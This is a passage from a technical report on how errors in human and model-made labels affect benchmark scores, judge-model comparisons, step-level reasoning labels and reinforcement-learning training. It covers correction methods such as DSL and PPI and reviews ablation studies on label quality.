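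*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) builds a general method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), on this kind of weighting. DSL trains a model to predict the human label from the automatic one and other information about the item. For each item, it takes the prediction g and, if a person checked the item, adds (y − g)/π, where y is the human label and π is the item's chance of being checked. The results hold even if the prediction model is wrong, as long as the researchers know π for every item and it is never zero.

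If reviewers had checked only flagged items, π would be zero for the other 9,000, and no weighting could recover the errors among them. Weighting also can't correct an audit of items that reviewers chose because they found them interesting, since nobody knows each item's probability of being checked. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) recommends recording these probabilities alongside the labels.

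*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) places DSL, prediction-powered inference and several similar methods in one family. All of them predict and then correct, but they differ in how they sample items, train the predictor and reduce variance.

### When reviewers are wrong or find few changes

All these corrections move the score towards the reviewers' labels, even where the reviewers are wrong. In the example, reviewers who anchored on the automatic labels might have found only seven of the 13 gains, along with the one loss. The combined estimate would then be 73.0%. Its standard error would fall to 1.5 points because fewer grades changed, so the estimate would look more precise even though the review was worse.

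Chew and Williams tested this problem in simulations of 50,000 items each, where they knew the true labels. Two human coders each labelled the same 10% of the items. The simulations estimated how strongly the label depended on a characteristic of the item. DSL with the coders' majority label was badly biased, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Combining the two coders' labels didn't help, because the coders tended to err on the same hard items.

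The same method's estimates of the overall share of items with a given label, which is closer to a benchmark score, were off by less than a point on average. But its intervals were too narrow and contained the true share in only 43% to 82% of the simulations.

The solution adds a second correction. An expert adjudicates a random part of the checked items, and the method uses those rulings to correct the coders' labels, then uses the coders' labels to correct the automatic ones. In the simulations, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Compared with using only the adjudicated items, the typical error fell by 17% when the coders and automatic labels were both good, by 10% in a more realistic case, and barely at all when both were poor. The expert can concentrate on items where the coders disagree, but some items where they agree also need a chance of selection, since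 the coders may share a mistake. The method still depends on the expert being right.

The variance formula can also understate the standard error when checking changes few grades. If checking 200 items had changed none, the formula would give a standard error of 0.5 points, as if the automatic key were perfect, even though the upper limit of the Wilson interval for grades that need changing would be 1.9%. In the example, only 14 grades changed, and each one moves the estimate by half a point.

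### How often uncorrected labels lead to false conclusions

Most tests of these corrections come from social science, where researchers use model-made labels to study, for example, whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing statements than another's. Egami and colleagues simulated such a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The simulated study's 95% intervals contained the true answer only 40% of the time, because the errors were spread unevenly across the texts.

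They also estimated how common each category was in 17 real collections of about 500 texts, with 100 expert labels for each collection. In one on misinformation, the model's labels were 77.6% accurate, and the share estimated from them was off by 9 points. The uncorrected intervals contained the true share in 0.6% of trials, and the DSL intervals in 96.2%. The typical error was 4.3 points with DSL and 5.0 with the expert labels alone, so most of the improvement over the model's labels came from the expert labels themselves. In a collection where the model's labels were only 36% accurate, DSL barely improved on the expert labels alone, with a typical error of 3.6 points against 3.7.

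Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 annotation tasks, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from a model's labels with the one from human labels.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and the smallest models did so in about half. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's labels, researchers would have found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels showed a difference, researchers would have missed it in 32% of cases and found one in the opposite direction in 4%. Some tasks gave wrong conclusions more than half the time even though their accuracy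 scores (weighted F1) were above 0.93.

Trying several models and prompts makes it easy to produce false findings. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues call wrong conclusions that result from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not they are intentional.

The 31% depends on counting each hypothesis as true or false according to whether the human labels gave a statistically significant difference, so a tiny change in those labels could reverse a borderline case. Error rates were highest near that threshold but remained high for clear-cut results. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones probably mislabel fewer texts.

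Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing some model labels with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. DSL and a similar method, confidence-driven inference, greatly reduced false positives but missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than replacement did. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives in about 10% of cases. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%.

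Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found more favourable results for the corrections. On four datasets, they compared each method's estimates with those from a full set of expert labels. Prediction-powered inference was closer on average than using only a subset of the expert labels. DSL was usually closer still, but on one dataset it did worse than both. They used at least 200 expert labels because the methods became unstable with fewer.

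Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Corrections help most when unchecked items greatly outnumber checked ones, and 15 of Baumann and colleagues' 37 tasks had fewer than 1,000 texts. A benchmark with 10,000 automatic labels and 200 checked ones is a better candidate for correction.

### Corrected comparisons between models

A claim that one model beats another is also a hypothesis, and testing it requires a separate correction for each model, because models differ in how often they repeat wrong labels. This takes no extra human work if people have checked the reference labels, because the same 200 checked labels can grade any model's saved answers. But if people have checked a judge's verdicts on one model's answers, they must read the next model's answers too.

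*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when builders skip that step. Two judge models graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with a known answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points better than Qwen in biology, according to the answer key.

| Method | Gemma's lead, first judge | Gemma's lead, second judge |
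|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, separate for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judges' uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that excluded a tie. Sharing one correction between the models made the error worse, because the judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead. Even with twice as many human labels, its intervals missed the true value for both judges. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal and the judges more reliable, the uncorrected verdicts still put Qwen about 4 points ahead, while PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

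Fiedler recommends stating whether a judge-based score is corrected and by which method, how many human labels the correction used, and whether the models shared those labels. Reports should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. If the judge can barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim about the result.

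## Checking rationales and step-by-step labels

The methods described so far mostly check answers, which usually have one right value or a short list of acceptable ones. Rationales vary more, because two people can solve the same problem by different routes. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether each statement in a rationale is true and whether the conclusion follows, instead of comparing the rationale with a reference text.

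### Why a right answer proves little

A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (2024), people marked the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, both olympiad-level sets.

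Newer models make such mistakes too, though most are harmless. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026), three frontier models wrote numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Physicists checked most of the solutions and labelled the first false step, if there was one. Two models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions, did the same for all of the solutions through a debate. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing where each proposed label came from. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

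The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the 24 solutions. Part of one question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude, a different quantity, falls. In the other 22 solutions, the model abandoned or repaired the faulty line of thought, made a false side claim that the answer didn't need, or made a calculation error that didn't change the result. The share of faulty rationales is therefore 16% with harmless errors included and 1.3% without them.

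Fluent text also persuades readers. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with a model's answer, whether or not it was right. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented fact.

The layout of a rationale also affects how well people find errors in it. In a user study for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people who read ordinary step-by-step text correctly judged whether the reasoning was sound 73.5% of the time and found the exact wrong step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive graph, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%.

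### Checking one rationale

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a solution in which a model looks for the prime factors of 10,101. In this adapted version, the task is to add the two smallest prime factors, and the reference label is 10.

| Step | Rationale | Reviewer's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The digits of 10,101 add up to 3, so it is divisible by 3, and 10,101 = 3 × 3,367. | Correct |
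| 2 | 3,367 = 7 × 481. | Correct |
| 3 | 481 is prime, so the prime factors are 3, 7 and 481. | False: 481 = 13 × 37 |
| 4 | The two smallest are 3 and 7, and 3 + 7 = 10. | True, but taken from the false list in step 3 |

A reviewer who compares only the answers passes this rationale. A reviewer who reads it quickly might also pass it, because step 3 shows no calculation to check. To test that step, the reviewer has to do the missing calculation. If 481 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, about 21.9. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 in turn shows that 481 is divisible by 13.

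The reviewer then needs a rule for step 4, which is true but rests on a false list. Yeadon and colleagues avoid needing such a rule by recording only the earliest false step. They also don't count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. Rewriting step 3 with the factors 3, 7, 13 and 37 fixes the error here and leaves the answer at 10. In the original problem, which asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors, the same mistake gives 484 instead of 40.

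### Faults in the rationales of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's question writers also supplied rationales, which the *HLE-Verified* team judged separately from the questions and answers. Among the 1,832 items that the team didn't accept at the first stage, invalid rationales outnumbered valid ones. In mathematics, 65.9% of the rationales were invalid, compared with 36.8% of the answers. The shares in biology and medicine were almost the same. In chemistry, 70.3% of the rationales were invalid.

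Reviewers reached far fewer verdicts in other subjects. In physics, they called 10.9% of the rationales invalid and 67.0% uncertain. In engineering and in the humanities and social sciences, they called about three quarters uncertain and almost none invalid. The low invalid rates there don't show that the rationales were better, because reviewers couldn't settle whether most of them were right.

None of these rates applies to HLE as a whole, because the items were already under suspicion. The 668 accepted items may contain faulty rationales too, since a fault in the rationale alone didn't disqualify an item.

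"Invalid" also covers very different problems. Among the items the team later revised, notation or formatting errors that affect the meaning made up 63.3% of the rationale faults in computer science and 40.0% in chemistry. The largest group in mathematics, at 40.1%, is harder to interpret because the paper defines it as contradicting established facts in its list of fault types but labels it missing information in its summary table.

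A faulty rationale can also help a reviewer find a wrong answer key. One HLE question asks for the minimum cost of a database query that must run without storing intermediate results. Its rationale ignored that condition and reduced the size of the tables first, so the answer was also wrong.

### When a faulty rationale matters

Ordinary scoring compares final answers, so correcting a rationale leaves every score unchanged.

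Rationales affect scores when a benchmark grades the reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), human graders award up to seven points for covering the steps of a reference solution and three for the final answer. A model can lose points for avoiding a wrong step in the reference solution, and may also lose them for taking a different valid route.

The reference label can also distort how a judge model evaluates reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight judge models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the reference answer. Giving them the answer and describing it as correct raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It didn't help them find errors in solutions that reached the correct answer, where the share flagged changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3).

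They then gave seven of the judges false reference answers. When the reference matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the reference contradicted a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step inside the reasoning. A wrong label can therefore lead judges to miss real errors and report errors that don't exist.

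Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answers wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 HLE physics questions they reviewed closely. They didn't test whether a false answer misleads human reviewers in the same way, but the evidence on anchoring suggests that people should also judge the reasoning before they see the reference answer.

Rationales matter most directly when they become training text, because the model learns to reproduce every sentence, including the faulty ones.

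### Refining model-written rationales

Builders who need many rationales often have a model draft them and people refine the drafts. For OMIBench, the science-olympiad benchmark, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write up to 16 solutions per problem and kept those with the correct final answer. If none was correct, they ran the model again with the official answer or solution in its instructions.

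The annotators had competition experience and had trained to at least bronze-medal standard. Each had to pass a 30-item calibration test by agreeing with expert labels at least 80% of the time. They then saw the problem, the answer key, any official solution and one or more candidate rationales. Written guidelines required them to check the logic, the calculations, any skipped steps, the match with the final answer and the clarity of the text. They could make minor edits, repair a rationale that had the right core idea, or discard it and write a new one. After the independent audit described earlier, a senior reviewer settled disputes.

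The procedure is careful, but there is little evidence that it improved the rationales. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.86 for the correctness of the annotations, which measures consistency. The main text gives the 20% saving in effort mentioned earlier without naming a baseline, while the appendix gives a saving of about 60% compared with writing every rationale by hand. Neither the kappa nor the savings measure how many faults the annotators removed. A blind comparison of the drafts with the refined versions would test whether the rationales improved.

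Indirect evidence suggests that such drafts need checking. People who rated rationales by o4-mini and Gemini 3 Pro for 100 OMIBench problems found logical errors in 46% of the key steps. These rationales were the tested models' own attempts, whereas the drafts had already passed a check for a correct final answer.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared ways of drafting rationales before producing 252,507 of them for 34 Chinese datasets. Two annotators scored samples of 100 rationales from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and faithfulness to the text. Rationales were much better when the model's instructions included the label, but wrong labels led to redundant and incoherent ones. The researchers therefore cleaned the labels first by having three models vote on each item and people review the items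 where the vote and the label differed. The researchers also filtered the finished rationales by rule and revised them by hand.

A model that receives a label before writing a rationale will argue for it whether the label is right or wrong, so the rationale is not independent evidence that the label is correct.

### Step labels from people and from sampling

Step labels split the work into smaller judgements. Developers mainly use them to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They then use these models to choose among candidate solutions or to reward good steps during training.

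The best-known human step labels are in OpenAI's PRM800K. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people supplied 1,085,590 labels for 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 remained after OpenAI removed labels used for quality control and those that labellers couldn't complete. To pass screening, labellers had to agree with expert labels at least 75% of the time, so the human labels are not perfect either. *Trust but Verify!* (2025) explains that for about 95% of the data, labellers saw the wrong solutions that the reward model at the time rated most convincing.

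Math-Shepherd replaced the labellers with the sampling described earlier, but this takes a lot of computing. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) used 23,040 GPU-hours to label about a million steps, with eight continuations per step.

As in the clinic example, sampling can mark a correct step as wrong or a wrong step as correct. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared sampled labels with ProcessBench's human labels and found both errors. The sampled labels placed the first error too early mostly on questions that the sampling model rarely solved. With the stronger of two models, labels that placed it too late clustered on questions that the model usually solved.

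The 10,101 example shows why. In the original problem, a continuation reaches 40 only if it factors 481 as 13 × 37. A better model does this more often, so it is more likely to mark the false step as correct. In the adapted version, almost every continuation would reach 10 despite the false claim, so even the soft label, the share of continuations that succeed, would be close to 1.

### How often automatic step labels are wrong

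Later checks have found both more and fewer errors than the 14% in Wang and colleagues' small test of Math-Shepherd.

| Steps checked | Source of the automatic labels | What people did | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K test solutions in mathematics | Sampling, with seven different models | Labelled the steps independently | 34% to 39% |
| The same solutions | Sampling, ignoring continuations that succeed by correcting the step | Labelled the steps independently | 29% to 33% |
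| 450 steps in generating software tests | Sampling, with a stricter pass rule | Inspected and corrected the labels | 10.2% |
| Steps in 50 attempts to answer questions by searching | A judge model, QwQ-32B | Labelled the steps by the same criteria | 16% |

The first two rows, from Xie and colleagues, are the best evidence on sampling in mathematics because the human labels existed before the automatic ones. But PRM800K consists largely of convincing wrong solutions, which are probably harder to label than typical solutions. Some of the disagreement must also come from human mistakes.

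The software figure is from *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026). It may be lower partly because the reviewers started from the automatic labels and could have been influenced by them. The labelling rule was also stricter. For example, at least half of the continuations from a first step had to succeed, whereas Math-Shepherd requires only one.

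The last row, from *PRO-Step* (2026), combines types of step with very different levels of agreement. When stronger models audited the same kind of label, kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which is close to chance. Reasoning steps made up 10% of that audit, so they barely affected the overall figure. The paper attributes the low agreement to how subjective it is to judge whether a passage adds useful information.

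People also disagree about where reasoning goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step where it occurred. Counting adjacent steps as agreement raised the last figure to 64%. The annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

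For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two people looked for flaws in arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program, and in most cases only one of them found any. Agreement was much higher for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), where three people labelled step errors in puzzle solutions and each pair agreed 89% to 93% of the time. All three were told to mark an error when in doubt.

Builders can reduce this noise by removing disputed solutions. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of finding errors in scientific and logical reasoning, uses three annotators per solution and leaves out solutions if the final answer is marked wrong but the annotators found no mistake. Some of these probably have faulty answer keys, but others contain errors too subtle for the annotators, and leaving those out makes the test easier.

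Reviewers can also use the sampling results to decide which steps to check first. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a "correct" label is least reliable if only a few continuations succeeded, so a step that passed on one success in eight deserves attention before one that passed on all eight. This ordering would miss the false step in the adapted 10,101 example, because nearly all continuations from that step would succeed. Builders who can translate steps into formal logic can avoid sampling. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to label each step.

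### Reward models trained on each kind of label

ProcessBench also tests how well reward models find errors. A model has to identify the first wrong step in a faulty solution and accept a solution that has no errors. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty and error-free solutions, so a model that accepts everything scores zero. Ding and colleagues compared reward models of similar size, most built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The last column covers a test in which each reward model picks one of eight candidate answers to each mathematics question.

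| Step labels used in training | Training solutions | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy of the chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's sampled labels | 445,000 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| PRM800K's human labels | 264,000 | 56.5 | 69.3% |
| Sampled labels, adjusted for the sampler's ability | 197,000 | 59.1 | 70.1% |
| Sampled labels combined with a large judge model's | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | 70.1% |

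The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels missed most errors. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95% of the sound solutions but found the first wrong step in only 4% of the faulty ones. The differences in the last column are much smaller. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, gives 68.7%.

The averages overstate the advantage of the adjusted labels. The model trained on them scored higher than the model trained on PRM800K's human labels on GSM8K (80.9 to 68.2) but lower on OlympiadBench (45.9 to 50.7), where it passed only 48% of the sound solutions, compared with 87% for the PRM800K model. The training sets also differ in size and content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label quality.

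The last row shows the reward model from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Much of the gain probably comes from the judge model, and the training set is over five times the size of PRM800K, so the high score is not evidence that sampling alone can match people.

Xie and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because they started from one set of 128,000 solutions. Training on the raw sampled labels gave an average F1 of 30.4. Ignoring continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step raised it to 44.3. Retraining several times, while replacing labels that differed sharply from the reward model's predictions, raised it to 57.4. The score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 out of 100 to 35.8.

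The cleaner labels also made the reward model better at choosing among eight answers, raising its accuracy from 71.5% with the raw labels to 75.9%. With the raw labels, it did worse than a single answer from the solver (72.7%), and with the cleanest labels it only matched picking the most common answer (75.8%). Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues all cleaned their labels automatically, so neither experiment measures what human correction of the sampled labels would have added.

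## Testing how much annotation quality matters in training

In most of the reward-model comparisons above, the training sets differed in size and content as well as label quality. An ablation separates these effects by training the same model twice, with labels that differ in only one respect, and comparing the results on the same test.

### Swapping the source of the labels

Ye and colleagues tested this with MedCalc-Bench. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions. One copy was rewarded for matching the benchmark's original labels, and the other for matching the labels that Gemini had recomputed. Both runs used the same random seed, so the questions came in the same order.

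In training, the label helps rank eight answers that the model writes to the same question. An answer earns 0.9 for coming within 5% of the label and 0.1 for having a readable format. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and several of the experiments below also use it.

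| Test | Items | Answer key | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested items | 50 | Physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| Test set | 887 | Recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
| Three other medical tests | 3,126 | Each test's own | 61.6% to 78.2% | 63.0% to 79.2% | About 0.9 |

The 13.5-point gap comes from the test with the most trustworthy answer key, because physicians produced the key independently of both training sets. But Ye and colleagues chose those 50 items from the largest disagreements between the two sets of labels, so the gap on typical items must be smaller. They also counted every "N/A" as a maximal disagreement, so the 50 probably include many notes that lack the information needed for a score. The original labels were always numbers, so part of the gap may come from one copy of the model learning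 when to decline to give a score, which is a real skill but a narrower one than computing scores.

The reported 95% interval for this gap runs from 10.6 to 16.6 points, which is narrow for 50 items. The choice of items alone gives each copy's accuracy a standard error of about 7 points. Ye and colleagues averaged the scores of many checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from late in training, and the interval seems to reflect only the variation between those checkpoints. It can't include variation between training runs, because each copy was trained once. But they repeated the comparison under nine combinations of two training settings, and the copy trained on recomputed labels scored higher every time.

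The comparison behind the 8.7-point gap favours the copy trained on recomputed labels, because the same Gemini procedure produced both its training labels and the test key. If Gemini consistently misreads a scoring rule, that copy learns the misreading and earns credit for it in the test, which raises its w. The correct answer in the key is also "N/A" for 66 of the 887 items, and the other copy never earned a reward for giving that answer. These items alone could account for up to 7.4 points of the gap. Grading both copies by the original key as well would show how much the result depends on the key.

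Ye and colleagues attribute the smallest gap to a small model's limited ability to apply what it learned to other tasks. That fits MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but it fits the other two tests less well, because they are later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, posted by one of its original authors, and ask for the same kind of score. The gap on these two was between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Much of the 8.7-point gap may have come from the better-trained copy sharing conventions with the answer key, or the revised tests may have kept some of the original errors and so penalised that copy.

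The regression behind the 0.9-point figure gives a p-value of 0.001 and an interval of 0.4 to 1.5 points. The interval is as wide as it would be if all 150,048 answers were independent, but each model answered every question 16 times. The small p-value therefore shows only that these particular models differ, and a second pair of training runs might not differ in the same way.

### Varying how many labels are right

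A second design trains models for the same task on labels of different accuracy. In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied this design to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. They trained a judge model to predict whether a single action helps to complete the user's request. At each step, the agent proposes three actions and carries out the one the judge rates highest.

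They trained one version of the judge on labels from people and two on labels from GPT-4o, which was given basic instructions for one version and improved instructions for the other. Experts checked 100 samples to estimate the accuracy of each set of labels. The table adds a Wilson interval for each estimate, and its last column shows how many of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the agent completed.

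| Source of the labels | Label accuracy | 95% interval | Judge's accuracy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | | 38 (32.8%) |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 86% | 78% to 91% | 86.3% | 39 (33.6%) |
| GPT-4o, improved instructions | 92% | 85% to 96% | 89.7% | 40 (34.4%) |
| People | 98% | 93% to 99% | 94.9% | 42 (36.2%) |

Better labels clearly gave a better judge, although the held-out labels used to measure the judge's accuracy probably came from the same annotators as the best training labels. The effect on the agent is much less certain. The agent solved only three more of the 116 tasks with the best labels than with the worst, a gain of 2.6 points, and the standard error of its success rate is about 4.4 points. The paper's main result for a judge trained on human labels is 37.9%, two tasks more than in this comparison, so other details of the setup seem to affect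 the score about as much as the labels do.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people should write the correctness labels. The expense may be hard to justify on their other benchmark, AndroidControl, which tests single actions. The agent chose the right type of action 77.4% of the time without help, 80.8% when it ranked its own three proposals, and 81.1% with the trained judge. Nearly all of the gain came from considering several actions, which needs no labels.

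Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark to test whether rationales improve training. They had GPT-4o write a rationale for each human label, then trained one judge on the labels alone and another on the labels with rationales. The agent chose the right type of action 80.9% of the time with the first judge and 81.1% with the second. This 0.2-point gain is too small to show that the rationales helped, though Chen and colleagues call it notable. The experiment also doesn't show whether checking the rationales would matter, because the annotators only spot-checked the data and nobody compared checked rationales with unchecked ones.

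### Removing a checking stage

Dataset builders can test a checking stage by training models separately on equal numbers of examples from before and after it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *VeriSciQA*, using multiple-choice questions about figures in scientific papers. A language model wrote each question and answer from the paragraph that discusses the figure, without seeing the figure. Text checks then kept a question only if a model could answer it from the paragraph but not from the caption alone. In the figure check, OpenAI's o4-mini had to choose the expected answer from the figure and caption in at least two of three attempts.

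Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that reads images, on 20,272 examples from each stage and measured the average change in accuracy on four outside tests.

| Stage | Questions available | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 261,116 | −0.37 |
| After the text checks | 55,372 | +0.24 |
| After the figure check | 20,272 | +2.05 |

Training on unchecked questions left the model slightly worse than it was without training. In another experiment, training on 500 fully checked questions gave a gain of 1.05 points, more than training on 20,272 questions that had passed only the text checks.

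Because of the checks, the three training sets differ in difficulty, and probably in subject, as well as in error rate. The figure check discards every question that o4-mini gets wrong, including hard questions with correct answers. A small human review did confirm that most of the rejected questions were faulty. But a model may learn more from questions of moderate difficulty even when no labels are wrong.

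The average gain also depends on how the four tests are weighted. Li and colleagues gave them equal weight, although they contain 4,000, 1,000, 250 and 122 questions. The 0.82-point gain on the smallest test comes from a single question. Weighting matters most in their comparison of VeriSciQA with ArXivQA, an older model-written dataset in which they had found 37 faulty items in a sample of 100. With equal weights, training on 20,272 ArXivQA examples gained 0.80 points, compared with 2.05 for VeriSciQA. If every question counts equally, ArXivQA gains about 3.8 points and VeriSciQA about 2.9. The noisier ArXivQA did best on the 4,000 questions that ask for a description of a figure, but it lowered the model's score on the 1,000 that require reasoning. VeriSciQA was the only large training set to improve the reasoning score.

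Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming v2*, removed a different kind of check. Their questions are meant to need several regions of an image, such as a flight number in one place and a departure gate in another. The check hides one region at a time from a model. If the model can still answer, the question may not need that region. The pipeline drops a question when this happens for more than one region.

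They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 7,000 questions made with this check and, separately, on 7,000 made without it. The model's average score on 11 benchmarks was 47.2 before training, 51.0 after training on the unchecked questions and 52.7 after training on the checked ones. The check raised the score on ten benchmarks and lowered it by four points on the other. Increasing the checked set to 20,400 questions added 1.2 points, less than the 1.7 gained from the check. Both training sets had already passed a test in which models from two families had to agree on the answer, so the experiment measures the benefit of removing questions with shortcuts and gives little evidence about the effect of wrong labels.

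Both pipelines used automated checks. Their results show that filtering can help, but human checks might help more or less than these did.

### Repeating the run

Training varies from run to run, so a single comparison can favour either option. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this happens. It describes a system for improving an image generator. The generator draws a picture from a prompt, a critic model lists the faults, and the system writes a fuller prompt that addresses them. Training then pushes the generator to respond to the original prompt as it would to the fuller one.

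The fuller prompt acts as an automatic annotation, and it may not fix the fault. In an optional check, the generator draws a new picture from the fuller prompt, and the system uses that prompt in training only if the critic, again a machine, accepts the picture.

Wu and colleagues trained the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 with and without this check, using one seed and otherwise identical settings. They scored both versions on GenEval2, which measures, from 0 to 100, how fully the pictures meet the requirements of 800 prompts.

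| Training updates | Without the check | With the check | Lead from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.45 | 13.27 | −0.18 |
| 40 | 27.69 | 29.94 | +2.25 |
| 80 | 33.21 | 36.51 | +3.30 |
| 100 | 37.27 | 35.31 | −1.96 |
| 120 | 36.36 | 36.91 | +0.55 |
| 140 | 39.43 | 36.86 | −2.57 |
| 150 | 37.94 | 39.37 | +1.43 |

The curves cross several times, so checking appears harmful if training stops at update 140 but helpful if it stops at update 150. Wu and colleagues had fixed update 150 as the end of training, which at least kept them from choosing the most favorable stopping point.

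They trained two more seeds with the check, and the final scores of the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.89. If runs without the check vary as much, the difference between one run with the check and one without has a standard deviation of about 1.3, almost as large as the 1.43-point lead. Detecting a true lead of that size 80% of the time would take six or seven runs of each kind.

An earlier comparison in the same paper is less informative, although its result looks more decisive. On an older version of the generator, training scored 35.07 with the check and 32.37 without it, but the run without the check also used a third of the learning rate and generated eight images per prompt instead of one. Wu and colleagues ran the matched comparison because these differences could explain the lead.

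Checking also uses computing time. In one 150-update run, the system made 4,188 attempts to produce a training example and kept 1,202 of them. Producing and filtering the examples took 154 GPU-hours, and training took 8. Some of the 154 hours would be needed even without the check, since the system would still have to draw and criticise pictures.

### Adding errors on purpose

In the experiments so far, nobody knew exactly which labels were wrong. Researchers who start from clean labels and add errors control the number and kind of errors. The kind matters because of how GRPO uses a label.

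Suppose a model gives eight answers to the clinic question from the start of this report. Five are 10:30, which is correct. Two are 10:50, from the common mistake of counting seven intervals instead of six, and one is 9:50. An answer's reward is 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise, and the table shows each answer's reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive number more likely and those with a negative number less likely.

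| Answer | Attempts | Key is 10:30 (right) | Key is 10:50 (common mistake) | Key is 4:15 (arbitrary error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 5 | +0.375 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 10:50 | 2 | −0.625 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 9:50 | 1 | −0.625 | −0.25 | 0 |

The model learns nothing from a question with the arbitrary key, because no answer earns a reward, but training on the key that repeats a common mistake strengthens that mistake. A wrong label therefore does the most damage in reinforcement learning when the model already tends to give the same wrong answer. This tendency also raises w in a benchmark, and it is likely when a similar model wrote the label.

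A third kind of error comes from a verifier that sometimes reverses its verdicts at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied it in programming, where the verifier runs three tests on each program. In one version of their experiment, the verifier reverses every test result for all the attempts in a group with probability p. A reversal turns each attempt's advantage A (its reward relative to the group, as in the table) into −A. The expected advantage is therefore

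(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

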